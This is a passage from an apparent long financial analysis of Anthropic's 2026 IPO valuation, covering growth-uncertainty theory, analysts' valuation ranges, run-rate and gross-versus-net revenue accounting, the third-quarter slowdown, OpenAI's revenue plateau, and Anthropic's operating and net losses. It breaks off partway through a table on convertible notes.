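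Anthropic fits this description well, since it is five years old and its revenue could plausibly stall or multiply several times. But the test that made the theory persuasive for the Nasdaq could not be applied to the May valuation, because privately held shares have no daily price swings to measure. Without that test, a defender can justify almost any price by assuming enough uncertainty.

The theory also assumes that investors do not demand a much higher return for the added risk. That is reasonable if a company's performance is mostly unrelated to the rest of an investor's savings. The assumption is harder to accept for AI in 2026, when AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500, because an investor who owned the index would lose on many shares at once if AI disappointed. A higher required return lowers the fair price and could cancel part of what uncertainty adds to it.

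### Why a fair price can still fall a long way

Critics can accept the mathematics and still expect a crash. In the first example, the buyer pays a price based on the average outcome, in which revenue multiplies by 8.2. If growth turns out to be 10 percent, which had an even chance from the start, revenue multiplies by only 2.6 and the fair price drops by 68 percent. Even if growth matches the average forecast of 20 percent, revenue multiplies by only 6.2 and the fair price falls by about a quarter.

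The fall could also come in less than ten years. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), an Advisor Perspectives column, applies the theory to AI using the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10 percent. If growth is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, the share is worth $55.56. If the chance of slow growth rises to 60 percent, expected growth falls only from 5 percent to 4.2 percent, but the share price falls 16 percent, to $46.67. Once investors know the growth rate, the share is worth $11.11 if growth is 1 percent or $100 if it is 9 percent.

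Pástor and Veronesi's defense of the Nasdaq's peak price is thus compatible with the crash that followed. Their theory answers the charge that buyers were foolish, but buyers could still lose heavily. Gensler could be right that a sharp fall is coming, and growth could still justify the prices that preceded it.

### What would count against the growth case

Defenders of Anthropic's valuation say it rose because revenue rose. The clearest evidence against them would be a revenue multiple that climbed while growth slowed. At the $1.5 trillion offer price, Anthropic needed annualized revenue of about $73 billion to keep its multiple at May's level. If revenue was lower, buyers were paying more for each dollar of sales than in May, and only faster expected growth could justify that.

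Terrats's version would be weaker if large customers cut their spending, or if the software companies that build on Claude grew but moved their work to cheaper models. This view therefore depends most on whether the revenue lasts. Terrats warns against judging the investment by weekly changes in its share price.

Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts instead that valuation multiples should fall as investors learn how fast AI companies can grow over the long run, even if the companies do well, because uncertainty shrinks. The theory would not explain multiples that stayed high after the growth rate had become clear. It also would not explain a high multiple on a share whose price barely moved, because great uncertainty should produce large swings.

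Before the listing, Ives told clients that if Anthropic held a value of $1.25 trillion to $1.4 trillion or more for several months, this would vindicate spending across the AI supply chain. By that standard, a lasting fall below $1.25 trillion would count against him. But prices can also hold for months in a bubble. This test is also lenient, since his range roughly matches the one Anthropic first proposed for its shares. At $1.25 trillion, the shares would trade at about $69, 17 percent below the $83 offer price.

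## The case that the technology is sound but the shares cannot yet be priced

A third group of commentators accepts that AI may change the economy but thinks buyers could still overpay for the shares. They believe careful analysts can defend valuations of Anthropic that differ by trillions of dollars, and that the evidence so far doesn't rule out the highest or the lowest.

In *Is Anthropic's IPO the Peak of the AI Boom?*, published in the personal finance magazine Kiplinger five days after the shares began trading, Ansari (2026) asked whether AI can transform the world while investors pay too much for its promise. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, had in effect already said yes in an interview with Krudy (2026), *Investors Should Beware Anthropic’s IPO*. He expected AI to do great things, but more slowly than its supporters believe, and called the offering "probably overpriced."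 His main reason was that companies choose the terms of an IPO to suit themselves, so buyers usually get a better price long afterwards. This reasoning applies to IPOs in general and is little help in judging what Anthropic is worth.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, comes closest to holding exactly this view. His June 9 study, *Anthropic* (Rolfes 2026), scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8. But he wrote that "quality is not price" and stayed neutral on the price.

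Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, fits this view less well. He valued the company in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026), and two days later, in *Anthropic* (Khan, 2026), he called the shares undervalued at the proposed price range. But he rated the uncertainty "Very High" and published low and high cases far from his estimate. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so the two firms are not wholly independent, though their analysts reached different values.

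| Estimate | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, June | $180–290 billion | $550–875 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |
| Morningstar, November | about $500 billion | $1.7 trillion | $3–3.4 trillion |

Part of the gap between the two middle cases comes from sales. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $47 billion in May. At the revenue multiples of PitchBook's middle case, $80 billion would support a value of roughly $940 billion to $1.5 trillion.

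Khan's cases differ mainly in how fast revenue grows over five years, which is 22 percent a year in the low case, 47 percent in the middle one and more than 60 percent in the high one. Those rates would bring yearly revenue to very roughly $140 billion, $360 billion and $550 billion by 2031. The valuations differ even more than the revenues because investors also pay less for each dollar of sales when growth is slow.

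### The revenue that each price requires

Anyone can reproduce the width of this range with a short calculation. Suppose a buyer at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, wants to earn 10 percent a year for ten years. Anthropic pays no dividends in that time and issues no new shares. Its value must then reach:

$1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion

If investors at that point pay 25 times yearly profit, the company needs a profit of:

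$3.9 trillion ÷ 25 = $156 billion

And if it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it needs revenue of:

$156 billion ÷ 0.30 = $520 billion

That is 11 times May's run rate, or growth of 27 percent a year for ten years. The table shows the same calculation for May's $965 billion valuation and for a profit margin of 15 percent. The last column uses Sacra's newer revenue figure without adjusting for the few months that had passed.

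| Price paid | Profit margin | Revenue needed in ten years | Yearly growth from $47 billion (May) | Yearly growth from $80 billion (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion | 30% | $334 billion | 22% | 15% |
| $965 billion | 15% | $667 billion | 30% | 24% |
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | $520 billion | 27% | 21% |
| $1.5 trillion | 15% | $1.04 trillion | 36% | 29% |

Five months of rising sales lowered the required growth rate by about seven percentage points, which slightly more than offset the effect of the higher price. Halving the margin has the largest effect, adding eight or nine points. In the hardest case, Anthropic would need more revenue than either Walmart or Amazon had in 2025.

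The growth required also depends on how long the buyer can wait. At the same 30 percent margin, a buyer at the offer price who wants to earn 10 percent a year over five years needs revenue to reach about $322 billion, nearly seven times May's level. Revenue would have to grow about 47 percent a year, compared with 27 percent for a buyer who can wait ten years.

The same steps also work backwards, from a forecast to a price. Take the $80 billion run rate and let it grow for ten years:

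- At 15 percent growth and a 15 percent margin, yearly profit reaches $49 billion. At 25 times profit the company is then worth $1.2 trillion, which justifies a price of about $470 billion today.
- At 30 percent growth and a 30 percent margin, yearly profit reaches $331 billion and the company is worth $8.3 trillion, which justifies about $3.2 trillion today.

It would be hard to prove either forecast unreasonable for a company whose revenue rose more than tenfold in 2025. The higher price is almost seven times the lower one, and the two are close to the ends of Khan's range.

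Rolfes used a stricter method in June. He found that $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, while the table asks for about $334 billion by 2036. He demanded a return of 12 percent instead of 10, and assumed that growth would drop to 3 percent after 2030. Under the Gordon formula, a company like that is worth about 11 times its free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment:

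1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = 11.1

To justify the same valuation, a company priced at 11 times its cash flow has to earn far more than one priced at 25 times its profit. Rolfes calls the lower multiple conservative for a company still growing quickly in 2030, and it probably explains much of why his values are lower than Khan's.

Even a correct revenue forecast would not be enough to price the shares, because their value also depends on the profit margin. *3 Key Questions Anthropic IPO Investors Should Ask* (Hawthorne and Khan, 2026) forecasts revenue of almost $360 billion in 2031. With a 30 percent margin on that revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $2.7 trillion at 25 times profit, and buyers at the offer price would earn more than 12 percent a year. With a 15 percent margin, it would be worth $1.35 trillion, and they would lose money.

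### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is new shares. A buyer's return depends on the value of each share, so if the number of shares grows, the company has to be worth more to give the same return. If the number grew 3 percent a year, it would be 34 percent higher after ten years. Anthropic would then have to be worth $5.2 trillion instead of $3.9 trillion, and would need revenue of about $700 billion at a 30 percent margin.

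Three percent is plausible. New investors received 6.7 percent of the company in May, and the public and private sales in November came to about another 7 percent. Those sales brought in cash, though, and existing owners are no worse off if the company sells shares at a fair price and spends the money well, whereas shares that employees receive as pay bring in no cash.

The 10 percent return is also an assumption. At Rolfes's 12 percent, the revenue needed to justify the offer price rises from $520 billion to about $620 billion. If the return stays at 10 percent but investors in 2036 pay 15 times profit instead of 25, it rises to about $865 billion. Anthropic's cash helps the buyer. Khan (2026), in a first-day note also titled *Anthropic*, counted $132 billion on the balance sheet, in addition to more than $100 billion from the listing. But Anthropic plans to spend heavily on computing, so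 little of that money may remain in ten years.

### Why published revenue multiples conflict

Readers who followed the news in 2026 could find very different revenue multiples for the same company at the same price. Most of the difference comes from which revenue figure the writer used. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had made a habit of announcing new run rates, and each one produced a lower multiple. These are the results for $965 billion:

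| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 210 |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 107 |
| Run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 69 |
| Run rate, April 2026 | $30 billion | 32 |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Full year 2026, PitchBook's June estimate | $35–44 billion | 22–28 |
| The same business counted more strictly | $25–35 billion | 28–39 |

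A multiple of 69 therefore comes from dividing a May price by February sales. The last row reflects a difference in accounting rather than in dates. Amazon and Google resell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Anthropic counts the full amount those customers pay as revenue, including the resellers' share. Rolfes removed that share, along with Anthropic's sales to Amazon and Google themselves, because both companies are large investors in Anthropic.

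An even wider gap appeared in the fall, when Anthropic reportedly hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic’s Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation*, calculated that this was 435 times 2025 revenue but just under 31 times the late-July run rate. It was about ten times the $190 billion to $200 billion forecast for 2028.

SpaceX's multiple varied too. The Irish Times put it above 90 in June, while market data that Euronext published in August showed 41.6. The August figure used analysts' revenue forecast for all of 2026.

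For a company growing this fast, the price looks absurd against last year's revenue and modest against a forecast for 2028, but the forecast assumes the growth that is in dispute. The latest run rate is a reasonable compromise if the most recent month was typical. Rolfes prefers it for that reason, and wants to check it against each quarter's results. Estimates go out of date quickly at this rate of growth. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so the full year will almost certainly exceed his estimate of $44 billion.

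Based on Sacra's revenue figure of $80 billion, the offer price was about 19 times revenue, slightly below the multiple investors paid in May. Those who bought at the first trade, at $111.50 a share, paid about 25 times revenue.

### What would narrow the range

Rolfes is the most specific about what would change his mind. His June study listed results that would make him favorable or unfavorable toward the shares:

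| Measure | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | above 45% | below 35% |
| Share of revenue from Amazon and Google | below 15% | above 30% |
| Run rate when the shares are priced | above $65 billion | below $55 billion |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Rolfes estimated Anthropic's at 44 percent for the second quarter, and thought a figure below 35 percent would cut the company's fair value by at least 70 percent from $965 billion. He expected the S-1 to establish the actual margin, but wrote that only the quarters after the listing could confirm the path of revenue.

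On Sacra's estimate, Anthropic easily passed the run-rate test, but its result on a later test was weaker. In October Rolfes wrote that third-quarter revenue well above $16.3 billion, the total if sales stayed at July's pace, would strengthen the case for a $2 trillion valuation. Actual revenue was just under $17 billion, about 4 percent more. By then he had also written, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, that to justify $2 trillion Anthropic would have to raise its margin from 44 to 70 percent, keep customers from switching to OpenAI, and have cash left over after paying for the next generation of computing.

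Hawthorne and Khan reduce the dispute to whether more businesses will adopt AI, whether models will keep improving enough to open new markets, and whether Anthropic can keep some of the value it creates. They are optimistic on all three but do not say what result would prove them wrong. On adoption, they note that Fortune 500 companies spending more than $100,000 on Anthropic devote an average of less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses to it. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it does not show that these companies want to spend more.

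Khan's high and low cases are easier to check, because a few years of sales should show which is closer. Anthropic takes 12 percent of all spending on software and IT services by 2031 in the high case and 3 percent in the low case.

New information could also widen the range. Khan reports that Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model research tasks by November, up from around 1 percent in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in a year. Khan thinks even his high case could be too cautious if AI begins to improve itself quickly, but he says this would widen the range of outcomes in both directions. ION Analytics, a financial news and data provider, wrote that $2 trillion "might almost seem cheap" if Claude fully automated white-collar services and enterprise software. It also noted that people still disagreed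 about whether the efficiency gains so far were worth the cost.

### Does this view avoid the question?

Critics can reply that an investor who is offered a share at $83 must still decide whether to buy it, and knowing that the range is wide does not help. Other analysts do commit to a view. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears," but still rated it a buy, with a target 13 percent above the market price, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

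A range also turns into a price as soon as someone attaches probabilities to it. Khan's three cases value a share at $25, $92 and $188. With a one-in-four chance of each extreme and an even chance of the middle case, the average is:

0.25 × $25 + 0.50 × $92 + 0.25 × $188 = $99

By this estimate, the offer price was a bargain, and the wide range made the share more attractive, as Pástor and Veronesi's theory would suggest.

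But nobody knows how likely each case is. If the low case has a 50 percent chance, the middle one 40 percent and the high one 10 percent, the average falls to $68, and the offer price was too high. The company's history is too short for its accounts to show which odds are right. Even after the S-1 gave investors audited figures for the first time, Khan's high case was more than seven times his low one.

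The fall in Anthropic's hoped-for valuation supports this answer. It dropped from $2 trillion in September to at most $1.4 trillion in early November, while the company's sales kept rising. Khan attributed the drop to investors' mood rather than the business. If investors had been able to estimate the value more precisely from profits, a change of mood should not have lowered it by at least $600 billion in two months.

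The view gives less support to the claim that buyers are overpaying. If the defensible values run from $500 billion to more than $3 trillion, a price of $1.5 trillion could as easily be too low as too high, and Fisher's "probably overpriced" needs another reason, such as the poor record of large IPOs. The view does support taking a smaller stake, since an investor who is unsure of the price can still limit how much a mistake would cost.

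## Whether the AI companies' revenue will last

Optimists, pessimists and undecided analysts all start from the same sales figures but disagree about what will happen next. Baker expects competition to push prices down, Terrats expects customers to buy more as they grow, and Khan's high and low valuations of Anthropic differ mainly in their assumed revenue growth. Anthropic's S-1 disclosed its quarterly revenue, customer numbers and contract terms. OpenAI is still private and has published nothing comparable.

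### How a company calculates a run rate

Anthropic adds two figures. It multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, and a month of subscription income by 12. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula from an unnamed source, and Willison quoted it on May 31. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost exactly a year. If usage brought in $2.85 billion over 28 days and subscriptions brought in $0.83 billion a month, for example, the run rate would be:

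(2.85 × 13) + (0.83 × 12) = $47 billion

The subscription part of the run rate is more dependable than the usage part, because most subscribers pay the same amount again next month, while a usage customer pays only for what it uses. A company that spends $100 million, perhaps to have Claude rewrite its old software, adds $1.3 billion to the run rate even if it never repeats the job. Anthropic also chooses when to announce a new figure, and has little reason to do so after a bad month.

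OpenAI appears to use a similar method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. OpenAI would not explain its calculation to Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may base an annual figure on revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

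### Anthropic's $47 billion claim against its reported revenue

When Anthropic announced a run rate above $47 billion in May, Willison argued that the figure was credible because lying to investors would be securities fraud and the S-1 would soon reveal the truth. The S-1 supports his argument, since it reports second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, or $46.2 billion annualized. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* made the same comparison using a leaked figure before the filing was public.

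A closer test has to allow for sales rising during the quarter. Anthropic had announced a run rate of $30 billion in April. If the run rate rose in a straight line from there and averaged $46.2 billion over the quarter, it would have been about $46 billion in mid-May and $62 billion at the end of June. This fits well with Anthropic's own claims of $47 billion in May and, as Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported, more than $65 billion by the summer.

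The $30 billion run rate in April, which the technology writer Ed Zitron had strongly doubted, is also consistent with first-quarter revenue. That revenue was $4.73 billion, or $18.9 billion annualized, roughly halfway between the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 and the April figure.

The test's one weakness is that auditors checked the yearly totals in the S-1 but not the quarterly figures for 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Still, a company is legally liable for false statements in a registration document, so these figures are much more reliable than those in a press release.

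Sales have also held up since May. Even if the fourth quarter only equals the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion. The run rate was a fair measure of sales in May, and so far it has been too low as a forecast.

### Gross and net revenue

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from Anthropic. These cloud companies keep part of the payment, and accounting rules allow two ways of recording such a sale. Under gross accounting, the AI company counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. Under net accounting, it counts only what it receives. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20:

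| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $80 | $80 |

The AI company ends up with the same money either way, but its revenue looks 25 percent larger under the gross method. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic uses the gross method, counting the full amount customers spend through cloud companies, because it regards itself as the seller and the cloud companies as distributors. When customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller and counts only its own share, which Patience puts at about 20 cents of each dollar.

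Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three cloud companies' marketplaces, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If the cloud companies kept a fifth of that revenue, reporting revenue net of their share would lower Anthropic's total by about 10 percent, reducing its $47 billion run rate to roughly $42 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, thought Anthropic hurried to file before OpenAI partly to "set the agenda for how a frontier model reports financials," INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* reports.

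The choice between gross and net revenue affects the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI more than it affects growth. Both measures rise at about the same rate if the share of sales through cloud companies stays steady.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

On November 2 Anthropic amended its S-1 to include third-quarter results. The figure below for the last quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months.

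| Quarter | Revenue | Increase from the quarter before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Growth rates normally fall as a company gets larger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. However, its third-quarter growth rate was almost the same as its rate at the end of 2025, so the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

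Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without those cuts and discounts, growth would have been about 52 percent, still far below 144 percent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts more weight on the quality of the models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that people disliked several recent Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

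The available evidence suggests that revenue is still growing. Sacra estimates that the annual run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, 23 percent above the $65 billion of late July. If the run rate kept rising at that pace, about $5 billion a month, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $21 billion, or 22 percent more than in the third quarter.

Even growth of 47 percent in one quarter would be fast enough for most buyers' purposes, since it equals a full year's growth in Khan's middle case. The risk is that growth keeps slowing. The quarterly growth rate fell by about two thirds between the second and third quarters. If it fell by two thirds again, it would be about 15 percent a quarter, or 77 percent a year. One more such fall would bring it to 5 percent a quarter, or about 22 percent a year, the rate in Khan's low case of about $500 billion.

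### Who pays Anthropic, and how easily they can leave

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. According to Sacra's account of the amended S-1, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based sales and 21 percent from subscriptions. Some subscribers are also businesses, so businesses probably account for more than 79 percent of revenue.

Large customers provide most of the revenue. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26 percent.

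Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier, counting those who had left as zero, were together spending about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers using more. If those customers kept their spending steady, Anthropic would lose its main source of growth even if none of them left.

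Two customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese news article that drew on a Reuters report. The often repeated figure of nearly a quarter of revenue from two customers refers to that year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10 percent, although the five largest together provided about 25 percent, or more than $8 billion. In the third quarter their share was 21 percent. Anthropic has not named the two large customers of 2025. QbitAI reports that some investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let users choose between models from several companies.

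Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, wanted to see retention and contract length before judging whether the revenue would repeat. Retention was excellent, but contracts are a weak point. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's pace. That total had grown 28 percent in three months while revenue grew 47 percent, so contracts covered a smaller share of the business than before.

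Anthropic also has to win much of its business again about twice a year. More than 80 percent of its current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers clearly adopt new Claude models quickly, but they also have frequent occasions to reconsider.

Anthropic may lose a smaller part of its revenue if it enforces its terms of use more strictly. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke those terms. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect many of these customers of distillation, which means sending a model enormous numbers of questions to train a competing model on the answers.

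Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its revenue might stop growing: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all" (quoted in IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is poor evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect.

### OpenAI's revenue in the fall of 2026

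By mid-August OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) cited. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. It also reported that this was some 20 percent below the company's target, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

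The change was abrupt, since revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters. According to Landymore and Forlini, the Journal's sources attributed it to customers who had stopped increasing their spending and to disappointment with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, though he praised the way GPT-6.2 operated a computer.

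OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly," that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, and that the run rate of its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. This is consistent with the report, because the third quarter ended in September, just as the plateau began. If advertising and cybersecurity grew in October and November while total revenue stayed flat, other revenue must have fallen. OpenAI gave no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the newer businesses are large enough to matter.

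Two months is a short time, and one anonymous account of an informal measure is weak evidence. But OpenAI did not deny the figures, and its investors had been counting on growth that did not happen.

### Weaker demand or a change of supplier

The plateau could mean that customers have bought about as much AI as they want at current prices. The case for pessimism about the whole industry depends on this explanation. But customers could also still be buying more AI from other companies, which would mostly hurt whichever company has the weaker model at the time.

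The case for weaker demand rests largely on customers' budgets. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that businesses were starting to push back against their AI bills, and that Anthropic was especially exposed because it depends on business customers. If many businesses capped what each employee or department spends on AI, they would remain customers but their bills would level off. The Journal's sources described the same pattern among OpenAI's customers in the fall. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent in the quarter after the June complaints.

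Anthropic's purchases also suggest that demand was still strong. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. A company whose customers were losing interest would have little reason to pay extra, although some of this capacity may have gone to research.

The evidence that customers move between suppliers is stronger. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the best model for a task, according to Sacra. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that Google's new Neon model was gaining share while OpenAI's revenue was flat. But OpenRouter measures the volume of text, and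 cheap models can handle a lot of it for very little money.

The two companies' combined run rate rose by almost a quarter, from about $105 billion in August to $130 billion, based on OpenAI's $50 billion and Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic. This is a rough sign that customers as a group were still increasing their spending. However, there is no public figure for Anthropic's sales in November, the second month of OpenAI's plateau. The companies also count cloud sales differently, so a customer who moves a dollar of spending from OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud to Claude on Amazon's raises the combined total by about 80 cents without spending any more.

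Demand for AI could grow while the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shrinks, which is close to what Baker and Krugman predict. This could happen if customers move work to models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented computers without paying its developer for each use. Cursor built one of its coding models, Composer 2.5, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Businesses that do not want to send data to China can use Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 through Fireworks, an American company that runs it on computers in the United States and does not keep customers' data. A customer that switches to such a model may use more AI than before and pay much less for it.

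So far these models have put only modest pressure on Anthropic's prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by $600 million, about 3.4 percent of what it would otherwise have been. That figure excludes revenue lost when customers left or sent routine work elsewhere, so the total loss to competition is higher.

On balance, the evidence up to early December suggests that OpenAI plateaued mainly because customers switched suppliers. The plateau coincided with a poorly received model, and Anthropic's sales were still rising for at least part of that time. But Anthropic's growth was slowing too, and the switching offers its shareholders limited comfort, because customers could also leave Anthropic if it released a disappointing model.

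### Figures that could settle the question

Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue will be the most useful number. About $25 billion would mean that it had kept growing at 47 percent while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, which would be hard to reconcile with weak demand across the industry. About $21 billion would continue the slower pace of August to October. About $17 billion would mean that both leading companies had stopped growing, and would be the strongest evidence yet that customers had reached their spending limits.

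OpenAI's next major model offers another test. If customers are switching between suppliers, a better model should restart OpenAI's growth and slow Anthropic's. If customers' budgets are limiting growth, even a well-received model should do little to raise the two companies' combined revenue.

Net revenue retention will fall from 900 percent in any case, because few customers can raise their spending ninefold twice. The important threshold is 100 percent, at which existing customers as a group spend no more than they did a year earlier. If cheaper models are having an effect, usage should grow faster than revenue. If Anthropic's customers process far more text but pay about the same, prices are falling about as fast as demand is growing.

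Outsiders can use Anthropic's S-1 to check its $47 billion against quarterly revenue, but they cannot do the same for OpenAI's $50 billion until OpenAI publishes an S-1.

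## Whether profits can cover the computing bills

In May the Associated Press attributed the bubble worries to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all losing more money than they made. Five months later investors could check this for Anthropic in its S-1, and the answer depended on the measure. For the first half of 2026 the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion but an operating loss of only $693 million, and its business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

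### Anthropic's operating results

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Of the three figures, it best shows whether customers pay enough to cover the company's costs. The first-quarter result below is the half-year result, a loss, minus the second-quarter profit.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of revenue |
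|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | –$1.7 billion | –35% |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +8% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –3% |

Over the nine months Anthropic lost about 4 cents on every dollar of sales, compared with about $1.80 in the first half of 2025. Much of the improvement came from a fall in the cost of compute, or computing capacity, relative to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that compute cost Anthropic $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

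The third-quarter loss had two main causes, Rijo reports from the amended filing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts and recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, which cost no cash that quarter. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Short-term compute costs more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so Anthropic lost money partly because it had reserved too little capacity in advance. It would have broken even if the short-term compute had been 12 percent cheaper.

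Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay as well as the donations. This profit was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Nolan notes that this was slightly more than in the second quarter, but that the margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. The adjusted figure is useful for judging whether the company will run out of cash, but it makes the business look more profitable than it is, because paying employees in shares reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company.

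Share-based pay also helps explain how Anthropic could have an operating loss but positive cash flow in the same half-year. Adjusted operating profit for the half was $1.62 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Interest on the company's savings added $1.1 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion or so of the cash flow probably reflects timing, such as bills that Anthropic had received but not yet paid.

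The investor Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, joked that Anthropic was a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side, since its interest income exceeded its operating loss. He pointed out that the interest will disappear as the company spends its cash. Tully gives another reason to doubt that the cash flow will last. Anthropic spent just $482 million on equipment and buildings in the half-year because it rented nearly all its capacity, but it has started to buy chips for data centers that other companies operate. Chips and related equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost.

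### How a rising share price produced an $80.7 billion loss

Nearly all of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and promises the lender 10 shares in exchange for the note. Its shares are worth $10 each, so it records a debt of $100. A year later, new investors pay $25 a share. The lender now has a claim to shares worth $250, so the company raises the debt in its accounts to $250 and records the increase as a loss. If it also made an operating profit of $5 that year, its net result is:

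$5 – ($250 – $100) = –$145

The company has paid nothing, and the debt disappears when the lender takes the shares. If the share price then fell from $25 to $20 while the note was still outstanding, the company would record a gain of $50. Under this accounting, a company's reported results get worse when there is good news about its prospects.

The rise in Anthropic's valuation between February and May had this effect on its accounts for the half-year:

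| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | –$0.7 billion |
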